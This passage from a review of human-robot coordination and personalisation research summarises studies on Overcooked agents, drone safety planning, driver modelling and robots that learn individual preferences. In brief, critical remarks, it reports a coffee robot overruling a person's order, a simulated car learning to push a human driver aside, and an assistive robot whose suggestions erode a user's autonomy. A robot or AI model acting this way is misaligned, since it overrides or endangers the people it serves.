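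Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied both partners and environments. They first trained partners by self-play across many kitchens, then trained a new agent with six of these partners and earlier versions of them. The agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which it couldn't do accurately without anticipating its partner's move.

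In a test with 73 people recruited online, each person played one game with each of six kinds of agent, in either the Coordination Ring or the Counter Circuit kitchen. The new agent scored significantly more than the other five, which included fictitious co-play and the method of Jha and colleagues. People also rated it as better at adapting to them, less frustrating and less often in the way. It had not trained in either kitchen, while four of the other agents had trained in the one where they were tested.

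This is good evidence that an agent can learn to work with strangers without any human data, but it doesn't show that human data is unnecessary. None of the six agents had trained with a model of real people, so the study lacks the comparison that Carroll and colleagues made. Its results also don't separate the effects of partners, kitchens and prediction. By Zhang and colleagues' measure, their partners were about as varied as those in fictitious co-play (0.30 against 0.31) and less varied than CoMeDi's (0.43), so more varied partners probably don't explain the result. Removing the prediction task lowered scores, but they tested this only with simulated partners.

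The agent seems to adjust to its partner's skill during a game. Suppose it is holding an onion next to a pot that contains one onion, and a pot further away contains two. With a well-trained partner, the agent tends to use the nearer pot, apparently because the partner will probably add the third onion. With a poorly trained partner, it more often walks to the further pot and completes that soup itself.

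Some newer work still relies on simulated people for testing. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) generated 6,000 kitchens for training and measured success in five new kitchens with a model of a human player.

The partners in this game differ in skill and strategy, but they all have the same goal of delivering soup. Even a perfect score would therefore be weak evidence of how a robot copes with people who want different things.

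### Predicting habits instead of single choices

An agent that has practised with many partners may cooperate well without explicitly predicting what a person will do. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, wanted to make such predictions without human data from the task, while also allowing for habits. The standard Boltzmann model can't account for habits because it treats each choice as independent of earlier ones. In their example, someone walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. The model still confidently predicts route B on the fifth day.

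Laidlaw and Dragan keep the exponential formula but apply it to whole policies:

P(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π))

J(π) is the expected total reward for a person who follows policy π. All of a person's actions come from one policy, so each observed action is evidence about later ones. The model can therefore represent someone who makes the same mistake every time.

Suppose the walker has one of two policies, each of which takes its usual route 90% of the time. If β = 1 and the policy that usually takes A is worth one point less in total, the model starts with a 27% probability that the walker has that policy, which gives a 32% chance of seeing A on the first day. After one day on A, Bayes' rule raises the probability of that policy to 77% and the chance of seeing A the next day to 71%. After four days on A, the chance of seeing it the next day is 90%.

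This works only if the engineer knows the reward. Otherwise, the walker might simply like the park on route A.

Overcooked has too many possible policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that takes the current situation and 1,000 random numbers as input. Each set of numbers produces a different policy, and the training favours policies that score well but differ from one another. They then trained a second network on thousands of games played by these policies to predict a player's next action from that player's earlier actions.

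They tested the forecasts on the 2019 study's recorded games between people, in three kitchens. The standard Boltzmann model did no better than random guessing. With less than three minutes of play from each player, the new model did almost as well as a behaviour clone trained on human games.

The gap is less dramatic than it looks, because most of the recorded actions were "stay", meaning the player did nothing. A version of the new model without the reward scored about as well as the full version, largely by predicting that people would stay. When Laidlaw and Dragan left those actions out, the version without the reward did poorly and the standard Boltzmann model improved, though it still trailed the new model and the clone. They had also fixed the Boltzmann model's β at 10. At β = 0 that model guesses at random, so with a β chosen to fit the players it should do at least about as well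 as chance.

Laidlaw and Dragan trained agents to cooperate with each model of a person, then tested them with a simulated human player. The agents trained with the new model scored higher than those trained with the Boltzmann model in all three kitchens, and came close to agents trained with human data. Letting an agent remember the person's earlier actions made little difference, even though such memory improves the forecasts. Laidlaw and Dragan think agents with memory may be harder to train. They didn't test any of the agents with real people.

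### When the person stops fitting the model

In a cooking game a bad forecast costs some soup, but near a flying robot it can cause an injury. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, studied a quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors, that crosses a room where someone is walking. The drone forecasts the person's steps with the Boltzmann model. For a person at position x who is heading for g, a step u has the value

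Q(x, u) = −|u| − |x + u − g|

This is the length of the step plus the distance that remains, with a minus sign because shorter is better. Fisac and colleagues treat β as the robot's confidence in its own model instead of the person's rationality, and update it after every step:

new belief in β ∝ P(observed step | β) × old belief in β

Suppose the person's goal is 4 m ahead, and the robot considers only three steps: 1 m ahead, left or right. The step ahead has value −1 − 3 = −4, and a step to either side has value −1 − √17 ≈ −5.12. The person has walked straight so far, so the robot is 97% confident that β is 10. Then the person steps left to avoid spilled coffee that the robot doesn't know about.

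| β | Belief before the step | Probability of a step left | Belief after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1% | 32.7% | 45% |
| 1 | 2% | 19.7% | 55% |
| 10 | 97% | 0.001% | 0.2% |

Before the person steps left, the robot estimates the probability of that step at 0.7%. Afterwards, it estimates the probability of another step left at 23%. Fisac and colleagues' drone rejects any plan with an estimated collision risk above 1%. If a step left would put the person in the drone's way, the drone could fly past on that side before the update but has to keep clear after it.

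The person is behaving sensibly, and β falls only because the robot's model doesn't include the coffee. The full method uses about ten values of β and gives older evidence less weight, so the robot's confidence can recover once the person walks predictably again.

A low β can make a robot more cautious, as it does with the drone, which prepares for more of the things the person might do. But the coffee robot, which also had a low β (β = 1), dismissed an order as a mistake and overruled the person.

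Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them around a simulated drone. They compared their method with drones that kept β fixed at 0.05 or 10:

- When people walked straight to a goal that the drone knew about, all three versions performed similarly.
- When people had to avoid a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about, the updating drone almost always kept a safe distance. Both of the others came closer to the person and took longer to arrive.
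- When people walked to two known goals and then to an unknown one, all three kept similar distances, but the updating drone was several seconds faster.

The recorded people couldn't react to the drone, so these results don't show how people respond to it. Fisac and colleagues also flew a real drone around a person as a demonstration. The 1% limit isn't a strict guarantee, because the drone saves time by estimating the risk of a whole flight from its single most dangerous moment. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is optimistic and rely on constant replanning to correct it.

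### Natural movements that make an assistive robot fail

A robot that touches people can't solve the problem by keeping its distance. *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (He, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) looks for ordinary human movements that make such a robot fail. In the paper's simulated task, a robot arm scratches a person's itch without knowing in advance where the itch is. The person also moves, and an unexpected movement can put the robot in a situation its training didn't cover.

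Anyone can break a robot's policy by making the simulated person thrash about, which reveals little about real use. He and colleagues therefore searched for a policy π′ for the person that maximises

−R(π_robot, π′) − λ · D(π′, π_person)

R is the reward the two earn together, and D measures how far the new movements depart from those of the original simulated person. The researchers estimated D by training a network to tell the two kinds of movement apart. With λ = 0, the search finds whatever movements harm performance most, while a very large λ keeps the person moving as they did in the robot's training. Trying many values in between shows how badly the robot can fail at each level of naturalness.

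Some movements that the network rated as natural still made the robot fail. The size of a movement did not reliably indicate the danger, because a policy can handle a large, ordinary movement and fail after a small, odd one. Training the robot with a varied population of simulated people made it more robust but left some failures, as the Overcooked results might suggest. He et al. also used the failures they found as extra training material.

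They then ran a study with ordinary users and with an expert who tried to make the robot do badly. The automated search found failures more effectively than the expert did, and its measure of robustness helped predict how the robot performed with users. But "natural" in this test means similar to one simulated person. The people assistive robots are meant for, such as someone with a tremor or a stiff shoulder, may move in ways that the network would classify as unnatural.

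### Which wrong assumptions can a robot survive?

One possible response to these failures is to have the robot assume as little as possible about people and learn to predict them from data, but Choudhury, Swamy and colleagues (2019) found in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* that this can require much more data. In their driving simulation, a robot car starts behind a human driver and tries to get past. One version of the robot has a theory of mind, meaning it assumes the driver is pursuing goals. It uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer the weights θ that the driver gives to progress, safe distances and staying in lane. Another version is a black box, a neural network that predicts the driver's actions without assuming the driver has goals.

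When the simulated driver matched the theory, the theory-of-mind robot did best and needed about a hundredth of the data. It could also learn from recordings of the driver responding to another car. The black box never learned to pass when trained on such recordings. It succeeded only when it could repeatedly drive with the simulated driver and retrain on what happened. With a real driver, that would mean practising on the road while the robot's model of the driver was still poor.

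Choudhury and colleagues then changed the driver in seven ways that contradicted the theory.

| What the theory got wrong | Which model did better |
|---|---|
| The driver has blind spots | Theory of mind |
| The driver swerves as soon as the robot angles towards their lane | Theory of mind |
| The driver dislikes having a car in their blind spot | Theory of mind |
| The driver can accelerate and turn only half as sharply | Theory of mind, though both did worse than before |
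| The driver minds a car beside them more than one behind | The black box, after 900 samples |
| The driver plans one step ahead instead of five | The black box, after 500 samples |
| The driver is slow, and stops dead when a car comes close behind | The black box, by a wide margin |

The theory still came out ahead under four of the seven errors, but three of those four barely tested it. Two hardly affected the interaction because the robot was almost never in the driver's blind spot. The third, early swerving, had no effect because both cars began in the same lane. Only the fourth, the change to acceleration and turning, clearly altered what happened on the road.

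The short-sighted driver shows why flexibility eventually wins. After 250 samples, the theory-of-mind robot had learned to change lanes and pass, while the black box still crashed into the other car. After 2,500 samples, the theory-of-mind robot was driving much as before, but the black box had discovered that it could stay closer to its lane and push the driver aside. (Choudhury and colleagues had told the robot to care only about its own reward, so this counted as success.)

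The study used only simulated drivers and one driving task, so the figures of 500 and 900 samples won't carry over to a kitchen. The more general finding is that a rough theory of what people want is most useful when data are scarce. In a final test, Choudhury and colleagues took both models trained on the original driver and paired them with the seven altered drivers without any new data, as happens when a robot meets a stranger. The theory-of-mind robot did better with all seven, including the driver who panicked.

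## Can a robot learn what each person is like?

Training a separate model for each person avoids the conflicts in pooled data, but each one needs a lot of data from its user. Gombolay calls this far from ideal, because every user would have to train their robot from scratch. Most methods for personalising robots therefore share some parts of the model between people and fit the rest to the individual.

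A simple case shows why this can work better than either extreme. Suppose people differ in how far they want the coffee cup to stay from the laptop, with a standard deviation of 10 cm between people. The distance that any one person leaves also varies between attempts, with a standard deviation of 20 cm. After n demonstrations from a new user, the robot could rely on that user's own average, which has a typical error of 20/√n cm, or on everyone's average, which has a typical error of 10 cm. It does best by combining them and giving the user's own average the weight

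w = 10² / (10² + 20²/n) = n / (n + 4)

| Demonstrations from the new user | Error with their own average (cm) | Error with everyone's average (cm) | Error with the combination (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 8.9 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 7.1 |
| 16 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 4.5 |
| 64 | 2.5 | 10.0 | 2.4 |

Other people's data help most when the robot has just started learning about someone, and hardly matter after 64 demonstrations. The calculation treats the overall average and the variation between people as known, so someone still has to collect data from earlier users.

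### A shared task and a personal style

A distance is one number, but a robot usually has to learn a whole reward function. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, split the reward into a part that everyone shares and a part that belongs to one strategy. Their method is called Multi-Style Reward Distillation (MSRD). For strategy i, the reward is

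Rᵢ = R_task + αᵢ · Sᵢ

where R_task scores success at the task, Sᵢ scores the style, and αᵢ sets how much the style counts. Neural networks represent both parts. Training cycles through the strategies and repeats four steps for each:

1. The robot attempts the task with its current policy for that strategy.
2. A classifier learns to tell the robot's actions from the people's. It puts the probability that an action came from a person at exp(Rᵢ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + π(a | s)), where π is the robot's policy. To improve, it has to give more reward to what people did and less to what the robot did.
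3. A penalty on the size of Sᵢ pushes anything that the strategies have in common into R_task.
4. The robot adjusts its policy to earn more of the new reward.

The penalty matters because the demonstrations reveal only the sum of the two parts. Suppose three styles of carrying coffee have total weights of −5, −5 and −9 for each second the coffee is above the laptop, and every αᵢ is 1. A shared weight of 0 leaves style weights of −5, −5 and −9, whose absolute values add up to 19. A shared weight of −5 leaves 0, 0 and −4, whose absolute values add up to 4, so the penalty favours that split.

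However, people don't always want what their demonstrations have in common. If a stiff joystick makes everyone tilt the cup, the method will treat the tilt as part of the task. If one person keeps the cup well away from the laptop because only their laptop isn't backed up, it will treat their caution as a style. MSRD therefore relaxes the assumption that people are interchangeable but still assumes they are near-rational. Chen and colleagues require every demonstration to be near-optimal for the task and use the same exponential formula as the Boltzmann model. They also keep each strategy's reward fixed over time.

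In simulation, this split worked better than both pooling and separate models. One task was to balance a pole on a moving cart, and the 20 strategies included leaning the pole slightly left or right. The shared part of the reward correlated at 0.998 with the true task reward, compared with 0.51 for a standard method that learned a single reward from all the data. The style parts correlated at 0.78 on average with the true styles, compared with 0.64 for rewards learned separately for each strategy. But the simulated demonstrators had learned from a task reward plus a style reward, so the data matched the formula that MSRD assumes.

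Chen and colleagues then tried the method on a real robot arm that plays table tennis. Ten graduate students guided the arm by hand through three strokes (push, slice and topspin), each played forehand and backhand. After 30 minutes of training per stroke, the robot hit 83% of the balls fed to it. With topspin, its best stroke, it returned 90%.

This shows that a robot can learn several strokes from real demonstrations, but it gives little evidence about whether a robot can learn what each person is like. The researchers assigned the strokes and kept only successful recordings that closely resembled the assigned stroke. The labels therefore describe strokes, and all ten students contributed to each stroke. The researchers also didn't test a pooled model or separate models on the real robot for comparison.

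### Describing a new user with known strategies

MSRD needs all the demonstrations at the start and a label for the strategy behind each one. A household robot would have neither, because its users arrive one at a time and don't announce their strategies. Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, extended the method to this situation. Their system, FLAIR, keeps a small collection of known strategies and handles each new demonstration as follows:

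1. It tries up to 2,000 random sets of weights on the known strategies. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1.
2. For each set, it runs a policy whose action is the weighted average of the actions that the known strategies would take. It then measures how far the situations this policy visits differ from those in the demonstration.
3. If the difference falls below a threshold, it accepts the mixture.
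4. If no mixture is close enough, it trains a new policy on the demonstration. It adds this as a new strategy only if it fits better than the best mixture.

Averaging actions sent the pooled coffee robot over the laptop, but FLAIR's second step offers some protection against this. Suppose the known strategies are the same two routes, 30 cm to the left and right of the laptop's centre. FLAIR should reject an equal mixture for anyone who went round the laptop. It can match someone who passes 25 cm to the right by mixing 1/12 of the left route with 11/12 of the right. No mixture reaches 40 cm to the right, so the robot needs a new strategy for someone who passes there.

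The mixture that reproduces a path may still misdescribe the person. Someone who always passes 25 cm to the right has no preference for the left, yet FLAIR gives the left-hand strategy a weight of 1/12. FLAIR also uses these weights to train each strategy's reward, which should score a demonstration with weight w ln w points relative to the strategy's own original demonstration. A weight of 1/2 lowers the score by 0.7 points, and a weight of 1/12 lowers it by 2.5. The left-hand strategy's reward therefore has to give some credit to a path on the right.

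Chen and colleagues found that fitting a simulated demonstration with a mixture took about 78% fewer practice runs than training a new policy to fit it equally well. They also tested FLAIR on three simulated tasks, each with 100 demonstrations built from five policies and random mixtures of them. FLAIR identified 17, 10 and 6 strategies, more than the actual five in every task, even though the data suited its method perfectly. Real people may not be mixtures of a few types.

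The real-robot test again used table tennis. One student provided the known strategies by demonstrating a push, a slice, a topspin and a lob. Another 28 students learned these four strokes, practised whichever stroke they preferred and demonstrated it five times. The researchers prepared 20 mixtures and picked the closest and least close for each person. They also trained a policy from scratch on each person's demonstrations, with 20 practice runs. Participants later watched the robot play all three in random order and rated each on a questionnaire. The table shows their average scores, converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

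| Policy | Did it do the task well? | Did it play in my style? |
|---|---|---|
| Closest mixture | 80 | 76 |
| Least close mixture | 68 | 48 |
| Trained from scratch | 63 | 69 |

The closest mixture matched people's style much better than the most distant one, so the choice of mixture clearly matters. The closest mixture's advantage in style over training from scratch is less certain. The reported p-value of 0.032 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. Several participants called the policies trained from scratch "jerky" or "noisy", so part of the advantage may come from smoother movement. A larger training budget would probably have narrowed the gap, since the method is meant to overcome a shortage of data.

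The study also tested only part of FLAIR. The robot never had to add a strategy, and its four basic strokes came from copying demonstrations, not from a learned reward. The participants had just learned those four strokes, so their preferred shots were probably easier to describe as mixtures of those strokes than the shots of people who had learned elsewhere. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method could struggle if its early users aren't varied enough.

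FLAIR fits its weights to a demonstration rather than a person, so someone whose style changes can get a new mixture next time. It therefore relaxes the assumption that people are consistent, as well as the assumption that they are interchangeable. But it still assumes that people demonstrate what they want, so it will copy bad habits as readily as good ones. The driving study by Basu and colleagues found that people, on average, wanted a car that drove more defensively than they did. One response is to start with a copy of the owner's driving style and let the owner adjust it, which the MAVERIC driving system allows.

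Another approach is to learn what the person was trying to do and then do it better. Gombolay describes Self-Supervised Reward Regression, which imitates a demonstration, makes the imitation worse by adding more and more noise, and learns how the reward falls as the noise increases. The robot then extrapolates to behaviour less noisy than the demonstration. This could remove a tremor or a fumble, but it is less likely to remove a steady habit, such as driving too close to the car in front, because less noise would only make that habit more regular.

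Gombolay's overview also covers DROID, a version of MSRD for settings where trial and error would be dangerous. It learns only from existing recordings and is unrelated to the dataset of robot demonstrations with the same name. The method's developers used it to infer the personal priorities of planners at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, who design routes for the Curiosity rover on Mars.

### Correcting a teacher's habits

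MSRD and FLAIR treat differences between people as styles to keep, but some differences are errors that a robot should remove. Behaviour alone doesn't show which differences are errors, so MIND MELD first gives people tasks where the right answer is known. Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay (2021), in *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings*, designed it for a kind of teaching in which the robot acts and the person supplies the action it should have taken at each moment. This should show the robot how to recover from its own mistakes, but people often do it badly, partly because, in a driving task, the car on the screen doesn't respond when they turn the wheel.

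The method starts with calibration. People watch recorded drives in which a simulated car strays from the best route to an orange ball, and they turn a steering wheel to show how the car should correct its course. A route planner calculates the shortest path, and a controller converts it into the correct steering angle, o, at each moment. The person's error is the difference between their steering angle, a, and o.

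A neural network learns to predict this error from two inputs: the person's corrections just before and after that moment, and a short list of numbers, or vector, that belongs to the person. Training adjusts the network and everyone's vectors together to reduce

(d − (a − o))² + |ŵ − w|²

In the first term, d is the predicted error. In the second, w is the person's vector, and ŵ is another network's estimate of w, based on the person's corrections and the predicted error. This term forces the vector to contain something that shows up in how the person corrects the car. For a new person, the robot keeps the networks fixed and fits only the vector, starting from the average of earlier people's vectors. On a new task, it subtracts the predicted error from each correction a, giving a − d.

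For example, suppose calibration shows that someone turns the wheel 50% farther than they should, and half a second late. If they turn it 30 degrees at 10 seconds, the robot can infer that the right correction was 20 degrees at 9.5 seconds.

Schrum and colleagues tested this with 34 people and 12 recorded drives. On a drive not used in training, the adjusted corrections were 63% closer to the planner's answers than the originals were. The vectors correlated with how far people over- or under-corrected (−0.69) and with how late or early their corrections came (0.70). They were not significantly related to driving experience, video-game experience or any of five personality traits.

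These figures describe only the corrections. Schrum and colleagues left testing a robot that learned from them to a further study. They also don't report how well a single adjustment would work for everyone. If most people steer late, some of the 63% may come from that shared habit, which a robot could correct without a personal vector.

MIND MELD drops the assumption that teachers are near-rational and equally skilled, but it still assumes they want the same thing. The planner treats the shortest path as correct, so someone who steers wide of an obstacle because they like more room will look like someone who over-corrects, and the robot will remove the margin they wanted. Schrum and colleagues acknowledge this limit and give the example of a driver who prefers a scenic route to a fast one. An engineer could reduce the problem by calibrating on tasks where preferences matter little, such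 as following a painted line.

The method also assumes that people make the same errors in every task and, if the vector is fixed, that those errors don't change over time. Suppose the person who turned too far improves with practice and now turns the wheel 20 degrees when 20 is right. A robot with the old vector will still divide by 1.5 and steer only about 13 degrees. The adjustment now causes an error, and recalibrating often would take up the person's time.

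*Reciprocal MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay, 2023) uses the same idea to improve the person's teaching. The robot learns how a person's demonstrations fall short and coaches them to do better, for instance by telling someone who steers late to react sooner. As Gombolay describes it, the robot reassesses the person during a series of teaching tasks and adapts its advice each time, which can improve its own performance. This relaxes the assumption that people are consistent, since the robot expects the person to change. Coaching also gives people a chance to object, which they wouldn't have if the robot adjusted for their habits silently. Someone who hears that they steer too wide can answer that they meant to. But the robot still needs a standard of good teaching, and a wrong standard would lead it to teach people to hide what they want.

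Other models track a person's skill over time without trying to change it. Gombolay describes a scheduling system for teams of people and robots that estimates how fast each worker is and updates the estimate as they learn. It sometimes gives people unfamiliar jobs to find out what they are good at. In a simplified manufacturing task, participants preferred robots that balanced these experiments against using workers' known strengths. Updating estimates this way suits factory work, where the robot can time every job, but is harder for a habit that the robot can measure only during calibration.

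### Asking people what they want

Language is a quicker way to tell a wish from a mistake, because people can say what they want. In *ProVox*, Grannen, Karamcheti and colleagues (2025) have each user type a goal before starting work with the robot, such as packing Skittles in the children's lunch bags. The user can also teach the robot new commands by combining simpler ones. "Pack", for instance, could mean picking up an object, moving it to the bag and letting go. A large language model then uses the goal and the commands to propose the robot's next action, and the robot acts only after the user agrees.

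In a test of the preparation alone, 26 people watched a video of an arm putting three items in a bag and tried to describe the job. The language model proposed nine helpful actions on average when given both the goal and the commands, about four with the goal alone, three with the commands alone, and fewer than one with neither. The participants taught 39 commands under 33 different names. Five people taught one called "pack", but some wanted the robot to do the whole movement, while others wanted to check its grip first.

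Grannen and colleagues then had nine people pack three lunch bags with a real robot arm while making sandwiches. The researchers compared ProVox with an earlier system that took spoken instructions but wasn't prepared for each person and made no suggestions.

| Average time (minutes) | ProVox | Earlier system |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 5.6 | – |
| Packing three bags | 11.6 | 19.0 |
| Total | 17.2 | 19.0 |

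The reported gain of 38.7% excludes preparation time, and including it reduces the gain to about 9%. At the same rate, the time saved would exceed the preparation time during the third bag, so the preparation would be more worthwhile for a longer job or if the user could keep the settings for the next morning. Participants rated ProVox significantly easier to use and more helpful, but the other differences in their ratings weren't significant.

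The comparison can't show how much personalisation contributed, because a robot that makes suggestions may save time even if it treats everyone alike. The researchers also told participants what to pack. The study therefore measured how well people could pass on an assigned preference, which is easier than working out and explaining their own.

ProVox relaxes the assumption that people are interchangeable, and it lets users edit their goal and commands when they change their minds. But it assumes that people can describe what they want. Gombolay cites research showing a gap between what people say they do and what they do, and notes that experts often can't put their reasoning into rules. Someone can easily ask for Skittles, but may be unable to explain how close a robot arm can come before it makes them uneasy. ProVox partly addresses this problem by letting users test commands in advance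 and approve each plan, so they only have to recognise a bad plan.

### Learning from what people ask for

A robot could avoid the preparation by watching what people already do. *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) uses this approach to interpret vague requests such as "help me with the laundry". A model that processes images and text rates how much each household task demands of the person. It gives physical tasks at home 15 ratings, including strength, reaching overhead, bending and memory. The robot then compares the tasks people do alone with those they ask it to do. Someone who folds clothes at a table but asks the robot to pick things up from the floor probably wants help with bending.

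When the person makes a vague request, the system lists possible tasks and scores each one:

overall score = relevance × preference

Relevance measures how well the task fits the situation and the person's recent activity. Preference is the estimated probability that this person would want help with a task that makes those demands. The overall score is the product of the two. If fetching detergent from a shelf scores 0.9 for relevance and 0.3 for preference, its overall score is 0.27. Picking up a dropped sock, with scores of 0.6 and 0.9, gets 0.54, so the robot suggests picking up the sock.

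Aliasghari and Nejat tested the system on recorded videos of someone at home. In each of three scenarios, the person asked for help with one kind of task (reaching high, bending down or lifting heavy things), then made the same vague request about laundry. They ran each scenario ten times. With the slower of two settings, at least one of the top two suggestions both fitted the person's pattern and helped start the washing machine in 9 of the reaching runs and all of the bending and lifting runs. Without the preference score, neither suggestion fitted the pattern in 7 of the reaching runs and 6 of the lifting runs. The slower setting took about a minute to produce its suggestions, and many people could do the job themselves in that time.

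These results show that the system can recover a pattern the researchers wrote into a script, but not that real people's requests follow such patterns or that people like the suggestions. In a second experiment, a physical robot helped a university receptionist, but members of the research group played the receptionist, the students and the instructor. Aliasghari and Nejat leave user studies to future work.

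PARAssist learns only from the past seven days, so it can adapt if someone injures their back. It handles requests less flexibly, because it treats every analysed task that someone does alone as a sign that they didn't want help. They may not have known that the robot could do it, or may have been embarrassed to ask. If the robot asked once about each kind of help, it would catch some of these cases, but answering would take effort that the system is designed to save.

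Watching people also reduces their privacy. In the home tests, the system processed an image about every 2.5 seconds, or 1,440 an hour. It keeps a record of people's actions, locations and activities, and can transcribe their conversations. Its ratings are based on scales used to assess whether someone is fit for work or independent living. A record that a person regularly asks for help with memory could be as useful to an insurer or employer as to a robot. The model that does most of the monitoring ran on the developers' own hardware, but they used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to analyse selected images. Storing the ratings and deleting the images would reduce the privacy risk, though the ratings are also sensitive.

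MIND MELD collects much less data, but that doesn't guarantee the data are harmless. Its personal vectors, which are only a few numbers each, were meant only to capture how people correct a car's steering, yet they differed significantly between men and women (p = 0.0015).

### When a personal model works against the person

In *Responsible Personalisation*, which grew out of three workshops on robots that adapt to individuals, Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) analyse five risks: loss of privacy, loss of autonomy, manipulation, dehumanisation and biased models of users. They argue that a robot's body could make these risks worse than they are with software on a screen. People notice a robot's behaviour more and may interpret it as intentional or caring, which could make them easier to influence.

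The evidence that a physical body gives an agent more influence over people is mixed. According to Andriella and colleagues, a review of 65 studies found that people generally have a better impression of an agent with a physical body. In another study, students learned more from a personalised tutor when it was a robot in the room than when it was a voice or an image on a screen. But some studies found no difference in trust between a robot and a virtual version of it, or between a robot and a smart speaker. Most of this research measures the benefits of social robots, so the added danger of manipulation is inferred from their greater influence rather than observed.

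PARAssist shows how a person could lose autonomy without anyone intending to manipulate them. When someone accepts a suggestion, the system stores the task as another example of help they want. Suppose a person asks the robot to pick things up while they recover from a back injury. The robot starts offering, they accept because it is convenient, and each acceptance makes another offer more likely. The seven-day memory doesn't break this loop, because each acceptance adds a recent example. The person may want to start bending again, and their doctor may want this too, but the robot has learned only what the person accepts. A separate goal, such as "let me do this myself when I can", would give the robot a basis for not offering.

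One response to such risks is to let people choose the robot's settings themselves. Andriella and colleagues call this customisation and consider it potentially more transparent than having the robot infer what people want. But it takes effort and disadvantages people who lack the time, confidence or technical skill to do it well. The nine people who packed lunch bags with ProVox were aged 25 to 28 and had some experience with robots, but someone with mild cognitive impairment might find the same preparation impossible.

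People could also inspect what the robot has inferred. Gombolay describes personalised neural trees, which combine a vector for each person with a decision tree. They learn from people who schedule work for teams of humans and robots. A scheduler who disagrees with the result could edit the tree directly, which would help them reject a habit the robot had copied. But the numbers in the vector may be harder to understand than the tree's rules, and Gombolay notes that decision trees help some groups of people and hinder others.

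Avoiding personalisation wouldn't remove the risk of bias either. Andriella and colleagues point out that a robot designed for the "average" user can ignore individual needs and reproduce the biases in its training data. They don't recommend more or less personalisation in general, but they discuss having people guide or approve what the robot learns. This lets people keep more control, but it slows the robot down. People's feedback can also be inconsistent and change over time, so the robot still needs a way to tell whether someone has changed their mind or made a mistake.
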